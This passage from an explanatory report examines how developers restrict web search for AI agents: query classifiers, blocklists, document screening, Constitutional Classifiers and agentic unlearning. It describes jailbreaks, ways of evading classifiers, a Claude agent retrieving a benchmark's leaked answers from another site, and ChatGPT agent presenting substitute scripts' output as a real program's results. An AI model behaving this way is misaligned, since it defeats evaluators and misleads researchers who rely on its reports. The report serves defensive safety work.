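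Restrictions outside the model are also easier to change. A developer can edit a list of blocked sites in an afternoon, or relax it for one customer, but restoring removed knowledge takes further training.

Knowledge removal is still worth keeping, in part because filters outside the model also fail. Shumailov and colleagues concede this, partly because the harm in a query can depend on its context. Restricting sources also doesn't change what the model remembers, so blocking a page achieves little if the model can recite its contents. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers an agent that searches the web and writes reports, lists both filtering of harmful training data and an input filter, but doesn't report how much either contributes.

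### Refusing a query

The system can check the user's message and the model's search query, and decline to run the search. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes such checks for an agent that browses the web and runs code. A fast classifier decides whether text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides whether the text falls into a forbidden category. The checks cover user messages, tool calls and the final answer.

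The fast classifier caught 96% of biology-related text. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard test, which included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. If both rates applied to the same text, the two checks together would catch about 80% (0.960 × 0.838). They should do better on ordinary misuse, which is less carefully disguised. OpenAI doesn't give a separate figure for search queries.

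Refusing queries works best when the query reveals its purpose, but works poorly against someone who asks a series of innocent-looking questions and combines the answers. Shumailov and colleagues add that a malicious user can learn from a refusal which subjects are worth pursuing.

False alarms burden honest researchers. In the hard test, about 35% of what the reasoning model flagged was harmless. The share could be much higher in ordinary use, where dangerous queries are rare. Suppose one biology query in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check stops 84% of the dangerous queries and 1% of the harmless ones (the 1-in-1,000 and 1% figures are invented). Out of 100,000 queries, it would stop 84 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, or about 12 harmless queries for every dangerous one. Most of the harmless queries it stopped would probably come from people in fields close to the hazardous subject, such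 as virologists.

The log should keep each refused query together with the queries around it. If several milder queries on the same subject follow a refusal, someone may be trying to get around the check, whereas an honest user may simply give up. OpenAI expects that anyone planning serious biological harm would have to use the model persistently for weeks or months, so reviewers need to connect sessions that look harmless on their own.

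### How retrievers handle malicious queries

A query that passes the check goes to a retriever, the component that ranks documents by how well they match. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) tested whether retrievers would find harmful text on request. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a dataset covering subjects such as cybercrime, weapons and harassment, and had a language model with weak safeguards write an article fulfilling each one. They cut the articles into 1,796 short passages, mixed these with passages from Wikipedia, and gave each retriever the original requests.

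The table shows how often each retriever found a passage written for the request. The last column gives each retriever's success on harmless questions that Wikipedia can answer.

| Retriever | Harmful match ranked first | Harmful match in top five | Harmless answer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 16% | 34% | 67% |
| Contriever | 50% | 72% | 67% |
| LLM2Vec | 61% | 82% | 76% |
| NV-Embed | 59% | 78% | 79% |
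| Promptriever | 49% | 78% | 74% |
| BGE-en-icl | 53% | 78% | 81% |

The last four retrievers are adapted language models. LLM2Vec and Promptriever come from models with safety training, but that training did little to stop them from returning harmful passages. A retriever ranks passages and cannot refuse a query unless a developer adds a way to do so.

BehnamGhader and colleagues describe performance on harmful and harmless queries as strongly correlated. If so, choosing a weaker retriever to make search safer would also make it worse for harmless queries. But DPR and Contriever did equally well on the harmless questions, even though Contriever put a harmful match in the top five about twice as often as DPR. This is only weak evidence that a retriever can be both useful and safe, because DPR may just perform poorly on requests unlike its training questions.

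A second experiment used 50 of the requests, with ten different passages for each. For each passage, a language model wrote a detailed query describing how that passage differed from the other nine. Promptriever, which can follow detailed search instructions, placed the intended passage about two places from the top on average. A user who can describe the missing detail may therefore find the one document that contains it, even among many similar ones.

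The retrieved text also weakened refusals. With ten retrieved passages in its prompt, the safety-trained Llama 3 8B answered 67% of the requests with responses that an automated judge flagged as harmful.

Finding harmful passages on the real web is probably harder than in the study, where each one answered a particular request and Wikipedia contained few competing passages. BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge that retrievers may also favour text written by language models. For requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, the four adapted language models ranked a matching passage first only 25% to 50% of the time, but in the top five 69% to 78% of the time. The percentages imply that there were only 32 such requests.

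### Blocking sites

A retriever returns whatever matches, so a developer may try to block dangerous sites. OpenAI names a blocklist as one of deep research's protections against disallowed content and invasions of privacy. It also prevents ChatGPT agent from visiting certain sites associated with harmful or illicit activities. Neither system card lists the blocked sites or measures the effect of the blocklist alone. On 55 handwritten privacy tests, the released version of deep research scored 0.96 and a version labelled "rails free" scored 0.69, but several protections may have contributed to that gap.

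According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, developers who build on Claude can set a list of allowed sites or a list of blocked ones, but not both in the same request. They can also cap the number of searches per turn. Anthropic says that finding a single fact typically takes one to three searches and comparative research can take ten or more. A low cap therefore hinders a literature review more than a search for one missing detail, and the user can get more searches by starting another turn.

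Blocking is most promising when the answers are on a few known pages. OpenAI tested deep research on challenges from hacking competitions, whose solutions were often online. With search, it solved 56.8% of the college-level challenges. When OpenAI discarded runs in which the agent had found hints or solutions, the rate fell to 39%, and for professional-level challenges it fell from 29.6% to 17.7%. The remaining rates were about the same as without search, so most of the benefit seems to have come from published solutions. OpenAI said it was working on blocking the sites that held them. Blocking might lower the rates less than discarding runs did, because a blocked agent could find another copy.

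Keeping a blocklist complete is difficult even when the developer knows exactly what it wants to hide. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) that an improved check found 11 cases where a team of agents had reached unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic updated its blocklist and ran those problems again without the leaks, and the agents still got eight of them right. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, a Claude agent in another run found the test's encrypted answers in a file that its web tool couldn't read, then looked for another copy and found one on a different site.

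Logs show blocked attempts for some tools but not for others. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool that opens pages, lists an error for forbidden addresses. The search tool has no such error for results that a blocklist hides. Because a search that matches nothing returns an empty list, a researcher whose results were all hidden could wrongly conclude that nobody has studied the question. An explicit message would be less misleading, but an attacker could learn from it that a relevant page exists.

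When the list misses a site, the visit appears in the log as a normal, successful one. A more useful sign is that the agent fails to open a page, searches for its title and opens it elsewhere. To spot this, the developer needs the queries and addresses, which Anthropic includes in the response by default. An optional setting omits some of these records when the model searches by running code, so a developer who turns that setting on may lose the evidence.

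### Why site lists fail on scientific papers

A scientific paper may be on a journal's site, a preprint server, a university archive and its author's own page. Reviews, abstracts, lecture slides and translations may repeat its main findings. Suppose that a paper has eight copies and that a blocklist has a 90% chance of covering each one, independently of the others (invented figures). The chance that it covers all eight is:

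0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

There is therefore a 57% chance that the system can still open at least one copy. Summaries and translations are even harder to block, because they may not share the original's title or wording.

Blocking whole sites would cover more copies of hazardous material, but most of their content is legitimate. If one paper in 10,000 on a preprint server were hazardous, blocking the server would also hide the other 9,999. Even the hazardous paper may have good uses. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a biological weapon can also be used to make an antidote or vaccine.

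Blocking individual pages would be more precise than blocking whole sites. Anthropic's search tool accepts the address of part of a site, but a long list can make the request too large to run. The developer would also have to identify every dangerous paper in advance and keep looking for new copies.

These papers may also be where a search agent helps most. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind ABC-Bench, tested a version of ChatGPT agent without the usual refusals on ten very difficult biology questions whose answers were in a single publication or spread across a particular set of them. The agent got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. The test was small, and SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the newer system. Still, blocking a list of sites about illicit activity would not stop an agent from reading ordinary scientific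 publications. Allowing only listed sites would mean either admitting the journals, with whatever hazards they contain, or leaving researchers with little to read.

### Curating a private collection

A developer can instead limit search to documents it has chosen, such as a hospital's guidelines and a few thousand medical papers. This keeps out all unapproved documents, including copies the developer doesn't know about. But researchers lose access to recent work and anything outside the collection's scope. A poor collection can even make answers worse. *LiveBrowseComp* found that unhelpful search results led models to miss questions they could answer from memory.

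Choosing documents on a large scale requires a classifier, which will make some of the same mistakes as a pretraining filter. These mistakes are easier to fix, though, because the developer can delete or restore a document without retraining the model.

A good retriever can pick out one passage from many similar ones, so a dangerous document that curators miss is still a risk in a large collection. Documents that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together, just as "cat", "big" and "striped" together suggest a tiger. Curators who judge each document separately would miss this danger.

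Failures are easier to trace in a private collection than on the open web. If every search result has a document number, the developer can find which document caused a leak, remove it and see who else retrieved it. If many searches return nothing useful, that suggests the collection is too narrow. Search records don't cover text that users paste in. Anthropic's page-opening tool also opens addresses that a user types, if the developer's site lists allow them, so a developer who wants to limit the system to the private collection should leave that tool out.

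### Taking a tool away

Some products have already been released without certain tools or connections. Deep research can run Python code, but OpenAI gave that code no internet access. At launch, ChatGPT agent's command line could download only images and certain datasets, and the agent could not use ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI set these two limits mainly to guard against prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the agent. They also close routes by which removed knowledge could return.

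Removing search gives more protection on some tasks than on others. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, deep research scored 28% with search and 27% without. On a test about virology experiments, OpenAI found that search did help, even though the answers weren't online. A developer therefore has to test its system with and without search on its own subject.

Limits on search can make a system less accurate for all its users, including those whose work has nothing to do with the hazard. OpenAI's deep research answered 86% of a set of questions about people correctly, compared with 55% for the earlier model o1. The models differ in other ways, but OpenAI says deep research relies heavily on search to reduce factual errors.

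A developer should also check that the tool is gone. Anthropic's service for managed agents includes web search by default, with no cap on searches. Newer versions of the search tool also run code unless the developer turns this off. Comparing the tools in the log with the intended list would reveal any that were left on by default.

Agents may also try to replace a program they can't use. OpenAI reports that when SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a protein design program, the agent couldn't install or run it. It wrote substitute scripts instead and presented their output as the program's real results. The same could happen after a developer removes a program on purpose. The log would show the agent writing code to do the missing program's job, and perhaps a final answer citing a program it never ran. A crude substitute may not be dangerous, but it could mislead an honest researcher.

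Each of these restrictions is only as strong as the network isolation beneath it. This concern became more pressing in July 2026 when, according to The Irish Times, OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face on their own.

### Wider access for vetted users

A developer can relax the limits on search for vetted users, as it can with biological software. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have vetting programmes. For other users, the limits can be broad. Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers safer for those subjects.

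When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it was building a programme for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. OpenAI considers each applicant's biosafety measures, security and intended use. Approved customers get detailed answers on subjects with both good and harmful uses, but the system still blocks help with weapons. A developer could take a similar approach to search by limiting the public to a curated collection while letting approved virologists search the wider literature.

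Requiring approval stops anonymous users from reaching the wider tools, but not an approved user with bad intentions or someone who has stolen an approved account. It also takes up honest researchers' time and adds to their paperwork, which may be hardest for students and independent scientists. Amodei suggests building on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already have for dangerous materials, but someone outside such an institution has no such protocols to show.

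Misuse of an approved account can look like ordinary specialist work, so reviewers need to see the user's stated purpose alongside the search log. If a vaccine researcher's account suddenly runs hundreds of searches on an unrelated hazard, it deserves a closer look. The researcher may have changed projects, or someone else may have taken over the account. OpenAI counts account takeovers among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit, along with misuse spread over several accounts, which reviewers could miss if they examine one account at a time.

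## Screening documents and tool outputs before the model reads them

A search limited to reputable journals can still return a hazardous paper. In context screening, software examines what a search or another tool has returned and blocks or edits hazardous text before the model reads it. Because the software checks the text rather than the web address, it can catch a copy of a hazardous paper on a site that isn't on any blocklist.

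### From a search result to an answer

For an agent that searches the web, screening would work like this:

1. The software extracts all the text that the tool returned, including tables, captions and program output, and records its source.
2. It splits the text into passages short enough for a classifier, with some overlap so that a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one passage.
3. The classifier scores each passage for how hazardous its content is.
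4. Depending on the scores, the software passes the document, redacts some passages or blocks the whole document.
5. A second check reads everything now in the context together, because passages that are harmless alone may be hazardous in combination.
6. When the agent has written its answer, a final check reads it before the user does.

The first five steps repeat every time the agent calls a tool.

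Suppose a doctor asks about a new vaccine, and the search returns a review of clinical trials and a paper whose methods section describes hazardous work. The software lets the review through and removes the paper's methods section, leaving its abstract and results. The agent can then answer the doctor's question without reading the hazardous part.

Redaction keeps more of a document than blocking does, but a model that still has the knowledge may fill the gap from memory.

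Context screening has to finish before the main model reads a document, which adds a delay to every tool call. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes runs a slow safety model alongside the main one instead of before it, to keep responses fast. A check that runs alongside can still stop an answer or flag an account, but the main model may already have read the document.

### Hidden instructions are a separate problem

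Agents also need protection against the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions this protection separately from its methods for detecting misuse. A developer might defend against injection by looking for instructions addressed to the model, or by training the model to treat retrieved text as information and never as commands.

Neither defence helps against a hazardous paper, because the paper contains no instructions to the model. A model that treats it purely as information will still cause harm by explaining it accurately. Conversely, a page with hidden instructions to send someone the user's files may contain no hazardous science. A developer needs to test for both problems, with different documents for each.

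### How retrieval weakens refusals

Screening matters partly because models don't reliably refuse to misuse what they retrieve. Several studies have found that models refuse less often once they have retrieved text, even when the text is harmless.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) examined this in the most detail. The researchers took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and collected 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects. They graded each page from 1 (opposes the request, for example with safety warnings) to 5 (fulfils it). They then gave the requests to eight open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, with and without the pages, and used a language model to score the responses from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

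| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| The request with the page's text in the prompt | 2.47 |
| The request with an instruction to fetch the page | 2.66 |
| An instruction to fetch the page, then the request | 2.44 |

When models were told to fetch the page, the share of responses scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. Models complied less when they fetched the page before seeing the harmful request, possibly because a model that has already started on a request is less likely to stop. A search agent usually can't fetch the page first, since it needs the request to know what to look for.

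The average score also depended on the kind of page. It was 1.80 when models fetched no page and 2.91 when they fetched pages that fulfilled the request. Even pages that opposed the request raised it to 2.25. One model refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after reading emergency advice for fire wardens. Pages on unrelated subjects did not raise the score (1.72).

The researchers suggest that a relevant page brings out information already stored in the model. The harmful details in these responses were often missing from the page. When the researchers masked the subject's keywords in opposing pages, two models went back to refusing, with probabilities of 65% and 81%.

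If this explanation is right, knowledge removal should help with pages that contain no hazardous facts, because the model would have less to add from memory, but it would not help when the page supplies the facts. Screening would catch pages with hazardous facts but let a safety warning through. These are predictions, because the study didn't include a model with knowledge removed.

The effect was much smaller in some commercial models. Opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude model by less than 0.1 points, compared with 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. For chemical and biological requests, the first three showed no increase. These models are all old now, and in the main experiment the models were given a page to open instead of being allowed to search.

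### What earlier studies found

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time with documents that a classifier had labelled safe. Unsafe documents raised the rate further, but most documents were safe, and 81.8% of the unsafe responses came from runs with only safe ones. Even a perfect screen for unsafe documents would have left at least four-fifths of the unsafe responses.

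*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared five language models in eight configurations, including agents that searched Wikipedia or the web. Retrieval lowered refusal rates on two tests of harmfulness and two of bias, towards the rates of models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. Adding safety instructions to the prompt restored only some refusals.

Another version of the same study, *Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (2025), attributes the decline to the mere presence of retrieved text, because neither the depth nor the accuracy of the search explained it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that unrelated pages have no effect. Wikipedia and web searches would both normally return pages on the subject of the question, so comparing them doesn't test relevance. *RAG-Safety-Bench* is a better test of relevance because it changes only whether the documents are random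 or on the subject.

Harmful text in retrieved documents can also make a model refuse harmless questions, as *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes. Screening out that text could help an honest user get an answer.

### Judging the page and the request

A screen can check the retrieved page alone or together with the user's request. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* tested both with Llama Guard 3, a small open-weight safety classifier from Meta. The table shows how often the classifier flagged each combination. The first two rows use the same pages, which either opposed or fulfilled the harmful request.

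| Request | Request alone | Page alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful request | 97.1% | 45.6% | 86.1% |
| "Summarize this page" (paraphrased) | 0.0% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| Ordinary trivia question with its own page | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

When the classifier judged the request and the page together, nearly all of its apparent effectiveness in the first row came from the request. With a neutral request, it flagged barely a third of the same pages. Adding a page even made it miss some harmful requests that it had caught when it judged them alone.

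On these figures, a developer would do better to run the classifier separately on the request and the page, and block if either is flagged. That would catch at least 97.1% of the pairs in the first row and 45.6% in the second, while blocking at most 0.4% of the trivia questions. Running it on both together could still be useful as a third check, since a page may be hazardous only in light of the request.

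The page scores are less reliable than they look. In another test, on a slightly larger set of pages, Llama Guard 3 flagged 39.4% of the pages that fulfilled a request, compared with 53.7% in the test above. The difference may be due to how the software presents a page to the classifier. Much of the material was also unrelated to hazardous science. The classifier's most common label was intellectual property, because HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text.

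Checking the model's answers worked better. The same classifier cut the share of harmful responses from 46.4% to 5.1% when models had fetched a page, and from 24.6% to 3.6% when they had not. It also flagged 21% to 25% of the acceptable responses from models that had fetched a page. Every request in this test was harmful, so that figure doesn't show how often the classifier would flag acceptable answers to honest users.

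Shortening the documents was a poor substitute for screening. Replacing each page with a 400-word summary left about two-thirds of the increase in harm, and giving the model only the passages that best matched the request left nearly all of it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has the most thoroughly tested classifiers of this general kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trains them. It starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifiers should allow and what they should block. A language model writes examples of allowed and blocked content. Anthropic adds translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, then trains smaller language models to tell the two kinds of content apart. One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

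About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and none found a single method that got all ten target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for use in a product.

A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was more practical. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

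Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system harder to beat and reduced the compute it needs. Attackers had found ways to disguise an answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. The new exchange classifier reads the answer together with everything that came before it. This took 50% more compute, so the team added a lighter classifier that screens conversations first and sends only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

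In the final system, that first check is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations the guarded model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A higher z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one alarming word in a harmless text is less likely to trigger it.

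| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. Screening clearly uses less computing than it did before. *Exstill* reports Anthropic's estimate that it now takes roughly 1% of the computing used to run the model. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last row is based on one weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, attackers would have been expected to find about 3.7 in that many attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none.

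### Whether the tests covered retrieved text

Sharma and colleagues say they tested a chatbot with preset questions, which leaves open how well the classifiers work in other settings. Cunningham and colleagues' main results also come from attacks that people wrote as prompts. Some of the ordinary traffic in their month-long test may have included search results, but the 0.05% refusal rate covers all traffic together. Neither set of results shows how often a classifier would catch a hazardous passage in the middle of a long paper.

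A classifier trained on conversations may do worse on documents, because a scientific paper containing hazardous information looks like any other paper and lacks the signs of rule evasion that jailbreaks usually show. Search agents may also read far more text than people type, so the 1% overhead may not apply to them.

The standard used in these tests also suits chatbots better than search. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concentrates on attackers who need detailed help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. In a public challenge with an earlier system, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight, after an average of 50 hours. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little guidance. Someone whose plan lacks only one fact may find it in a single document.

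The probe may not suit a model with knowledge removed, because it relies on that model's activations, and filtered models in earlier experiments had difficulty distinguishing one medical specialty from another. A developer may therefore need a separate classifier that retains knowledge of the subject. The probe saves money only because the guarded model has already processed the text. To screen a document beforehand, the developer would have to run the model on it separately and discard the result if the probe flagged the document.

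A screen can also fail because of how the developer connects it. In the early tests of Constitutional Classifiers, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. In a search system, the equivalent error would let a blocked document reach the model's context, so a developer should check the context and not just the classifier's log.

### When nearly all documents are harmless

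As with search queries, a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a collection has one million documents, of which 100 are hazardous, and a classifier catches 95% of the hazardous ones while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest (invented figures). It catches 95 hazardous documents and misses five. It also blocks 0.5% of 999,900 harmless documents, or about 5,000. The share of blocks that are right is:

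95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

For half the blocks to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless document in 10,000.

Whether 5,000 wrong blocks are acceptable depends on which documents are blocked. If they were spread evenly over a million documents, most users would never notice. But they will probably be concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous one, where a few researchers could lose access to much of their literature. An agent that reads many documents is also more likely to lose one. With a 0.5% false-alarm rate, an agent that needs 40 harmless documents for a report has an 18% chance of losing at least one.

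A second, more accurate classifier can reduce the number of harmless documents blocked. Suppose it rechecks only the 5,095 flagged documents and confirms 95% of the hazardous ones and 2% of the harmless ones. About 90 hazardous documents and 100 harmless ones would stay blocked, so nearly half the blocks would be right, but five more hazardous documents would get through. People could do the second check for a fixed collection, though at ten minutes per document it would take about 850 hours. They would be too slow to do it for live web searches.

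Hazardous documents are more common in some searches than in others. If one in 100 results of specialist virology searches were hazardous and the original classifier's error rates stayed the same, about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct. But its false-alarm rate would probably rise, because harmless virology papers resemble hazardous ones more closely than cookery pages do. If it rose to 10% on those papers, only about 9% of the blocks would be correct. A developer should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on papers from neighbouring fields rather than on a random sample of the web.

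### When the same fact is in ten documents

Missing 5% of hazardous documents sounds like a small risk, but a fact often appears in more than one. Suppose it appears in ten, and the classifier catches each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The classifier would have to catch 99.5% of hazardous documents to bring that down to 5%. The risk exists even without a determined attacker, because an agent may search again and open another document when one is blocked.

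The calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, which is rarely true. If the ten documents are identical and the classifier always gives the same text the same score, it catches all of them or none. The chance of a leak is then only 5%, but a text the classifier misses gets through every time. With real copies, the mistakes are partly correlated, because a review may repeat a paper's wording, while a translation or a set of lecture slides may look quite different to the classifier.

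Correlated mistakes thus make a leak less likely when they occur across copies, but more likely when they occur across checks. Suppose a check on the final answer catches 90% of leaks. If its mistakes are independent of the document classifier's, the 40% chance of a leak falls to 4%. If both checks tend to miss leaks with the same unusual wording, the chance could stay close to 40%.

A developer should choose checks that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining their probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other.

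The developer can also have the screen compare later results with passages it has already blocked, and apply a stricter threshold to those with a similar meaning. This would help catch close paraphrases and translations, but it would also block more harmless papers on the same subject.

Offline monitoring can find some of the documents that the first check misses. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers on past conversations, where speed doesn't matter. A developer could do the same with retrieved documents, then use the log to see who received the missed ones. This comes too late for the original answer, but the developer can block later copies of the document.

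### Harmless fragments that matter together

A screen that checks each document separately will miss a hazard that arises only when the agent combines them. One paper might describe a material, another a technique, and a third the conditions under which they work together, and each could be ordinary science.

The evidence on this comes from attacks on chatbots. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text and have the model put it back together. The original input classifier missed these requests, but they often became detectable once the model began its answer. The same should be true of retrieved fragments, since they may first appear together in the answer. An agent can act on the combined information without describing it, for example by choosing settings for a scientific program, so the check should cover its tool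 calls as well as its answers.

Attackers who disguised their requests got less accurate answers. On a difficult science test, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. An agent that combines ordinary papers has nothing to disguise, so it wouldn't lose accuracy this way.

Checking the accumulated context can take a lot of compute. If the classifier rereads everything each time the agent adds a document, a run with 40 documents requires 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 document readings instead of 40. Storing the computations from earlier readings avoids most of the repetition, as Cunningham and colleagues do when they check an answer as the model writes it. Checking a running summary would take less compute, but the summary could leave out the detail that makes the combination of documents hazardous.

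Deciding when a combination is dangerous is harder. A graduate student writing a literature review also combines information about materials, techniques and conditions. The classifier has to judge whether the result gives practical help with something harmful, which may take nearly as much expertise as combining the information.

### Code and data files

A text classifier may have little evidence to use when a tool returns a table of numbers or a biological sequence. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how general language models respond when asked to screen biological sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% and 37.6%, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 let every toxin sequence through, and the only sequence it rejected was harmless.

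A refusal doesn't show that the model identified the sequence. Counting refusals as correct detections makes the models' detection rates look about ten times as high as they do without refusals. A developer who wants to screen sequences should use dedicated software, such as the programs that DNA suppliers use to compare orders with known hazards, and send the language model only the result.

A program's output can be hazardous even if its source code looks ordinary, so the screen has to check the output of every run as well as the files that the agent opens. When the agent only needs a result, a program can process the data and return a single number or a short table, which keeps the rest of the file out of the context. If the screen can't interpret a file type, the safest default is to block it for the public and allow it for vetted users.

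### Papers with both good and harmful uses

The hardest documents to screen are those that a vaccine researcher needs and an attacker could misuse. No classifier can decide from the text alone whether to block them.

A developer can still choose what to block. The constitution in Anthropic's system distinguishes explaining school chemistry from helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues consider its rules on permitted content essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. A constitution for documents could likewise allow findings, safety information and general explanations while restricting detailed methods for a short list of hazards.

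Specialists will probably still get a disproportionate share of the false alarms. Sharma and colleagues report that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, so the 0.38-point average understates the effect on chemists.

Redaction can reduce the burden on researchers, since many need a paper's findings more often than its full method. Those who need everything could be exempted after vetting. Anthropic manually vets some customers and gives them models whose output the real-time classifiers don't restrict. A search system could make narrower exemptions, letting an approved virologist read virology papers in full while still screening other hazardous subjects.

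## Open-weight models, where the user chooses the tools

Vetted accounts, search limits and document screens all need someone to run them. On a company's own servers, the company does this. An open-weight model runs wherever someone has downloaded it, and this changes what its developer can rely on:

1. Search limits and context screening are software that runs around the model, outside its weights.
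2. Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses the software around it.
3. The only protection sure to travel with the model is therefore whatever the developer has built into the weights.
4. Knowledge removal is built into the weights, but it doesn't stop the user from adding a search tool that brings the knowledge back.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think releasing filters alongside an open-weight model can be very valuable, but note that anyone with the weights can easily switch the filters off. The filters mainly help companies that want a safe product and leave them on.

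The person asking an open-weight model questions doesn't always choose its tools. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and people who can't afford it may rent access from a hosting company. The host then chooses the software and can screen searches as a developer would. But a user who dislikes one host's rules can look for another host.

Step 3 is too optimistic, because users can also change the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make this harder. People have already trained the safeguards out of thousands of open-weight text models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that low-skilled users can download a version that a more capable team has already altered.

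A developer can't withdraw a flawed open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with users' copies of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

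### Training the model not to look

A developer who can't control the tools can still try to influence how the model uses them. Chen and colleagues designed a method, which they call agentic tool unlearning, for cases where one party releases a model and another chooses its prompts and tools. The first stage is ordinary unlearning, which in their tests lost more than half of its effect once the model had tools. The second stage trains the unlearned model not to look for the target knowledge or reveal it.

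In Stage 2, the model works on forget questions and retain questions in a simulated environment with tools such as web search and databases. Some retain questions cover related facts that the model should keep. The retain set also includes 80 exercises with unrelated tools, such as a calendar and an order-lookup system, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid tools altogether.

A separate language model acts as judge. It reads each complete run, including the tool calls and their results, and gives it a reward.

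| Reward | Forget question | Retain question |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | Safe refusal or uninformative response | Correct, helpful answer, using tools if needed |
| +0.5 | | Partly correct answer or small formatting fault |
| +0.3 | Ambiguous response with no clear leak | |
| 0.0 | | Unclear answer |
| −0.5 | Tool use that seeks the target, but no answer appears | Wrong or unsupported answer, or irrelevant tool use |
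| −1.0 | Information about the target appears in the run | Needless refusal or serious fabrication |
| −2.0 | The final response reveals the answer | |

On forget questions, the agent loses reward as soon as it searches for the answer, even if it finds nothing. The rewards in the retain column make refusing every question a bad strategy.

### How four rewards change the weights

Chen and colleagues turn the rewards into training with a method called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

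1. The model attempts the same question four times.
2. The judge gives each run a reward.
3. The software compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the run's advantage.
4. Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and runs with a negative advantage less likely.

For a run with reward R, the advantage is:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

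Suppose four runs on one forget question receive rewards of +1.0, −0.5, −1.0 and −2.0. Their mean is −2.5 / 4 = −0.625. The differences from the mean are 1.625, 0.125, −0.375 and −1.375. Their squares add up to 4.6875, so the sample standard deviation is √(4.6875 / 3) = 1.25. Dividing each difference by 1.25 gives the advantages.

| What happened in the run | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | +1.0 | +1.3 |
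| It searched for the target and found nothing | −0.5 | +0.1 |
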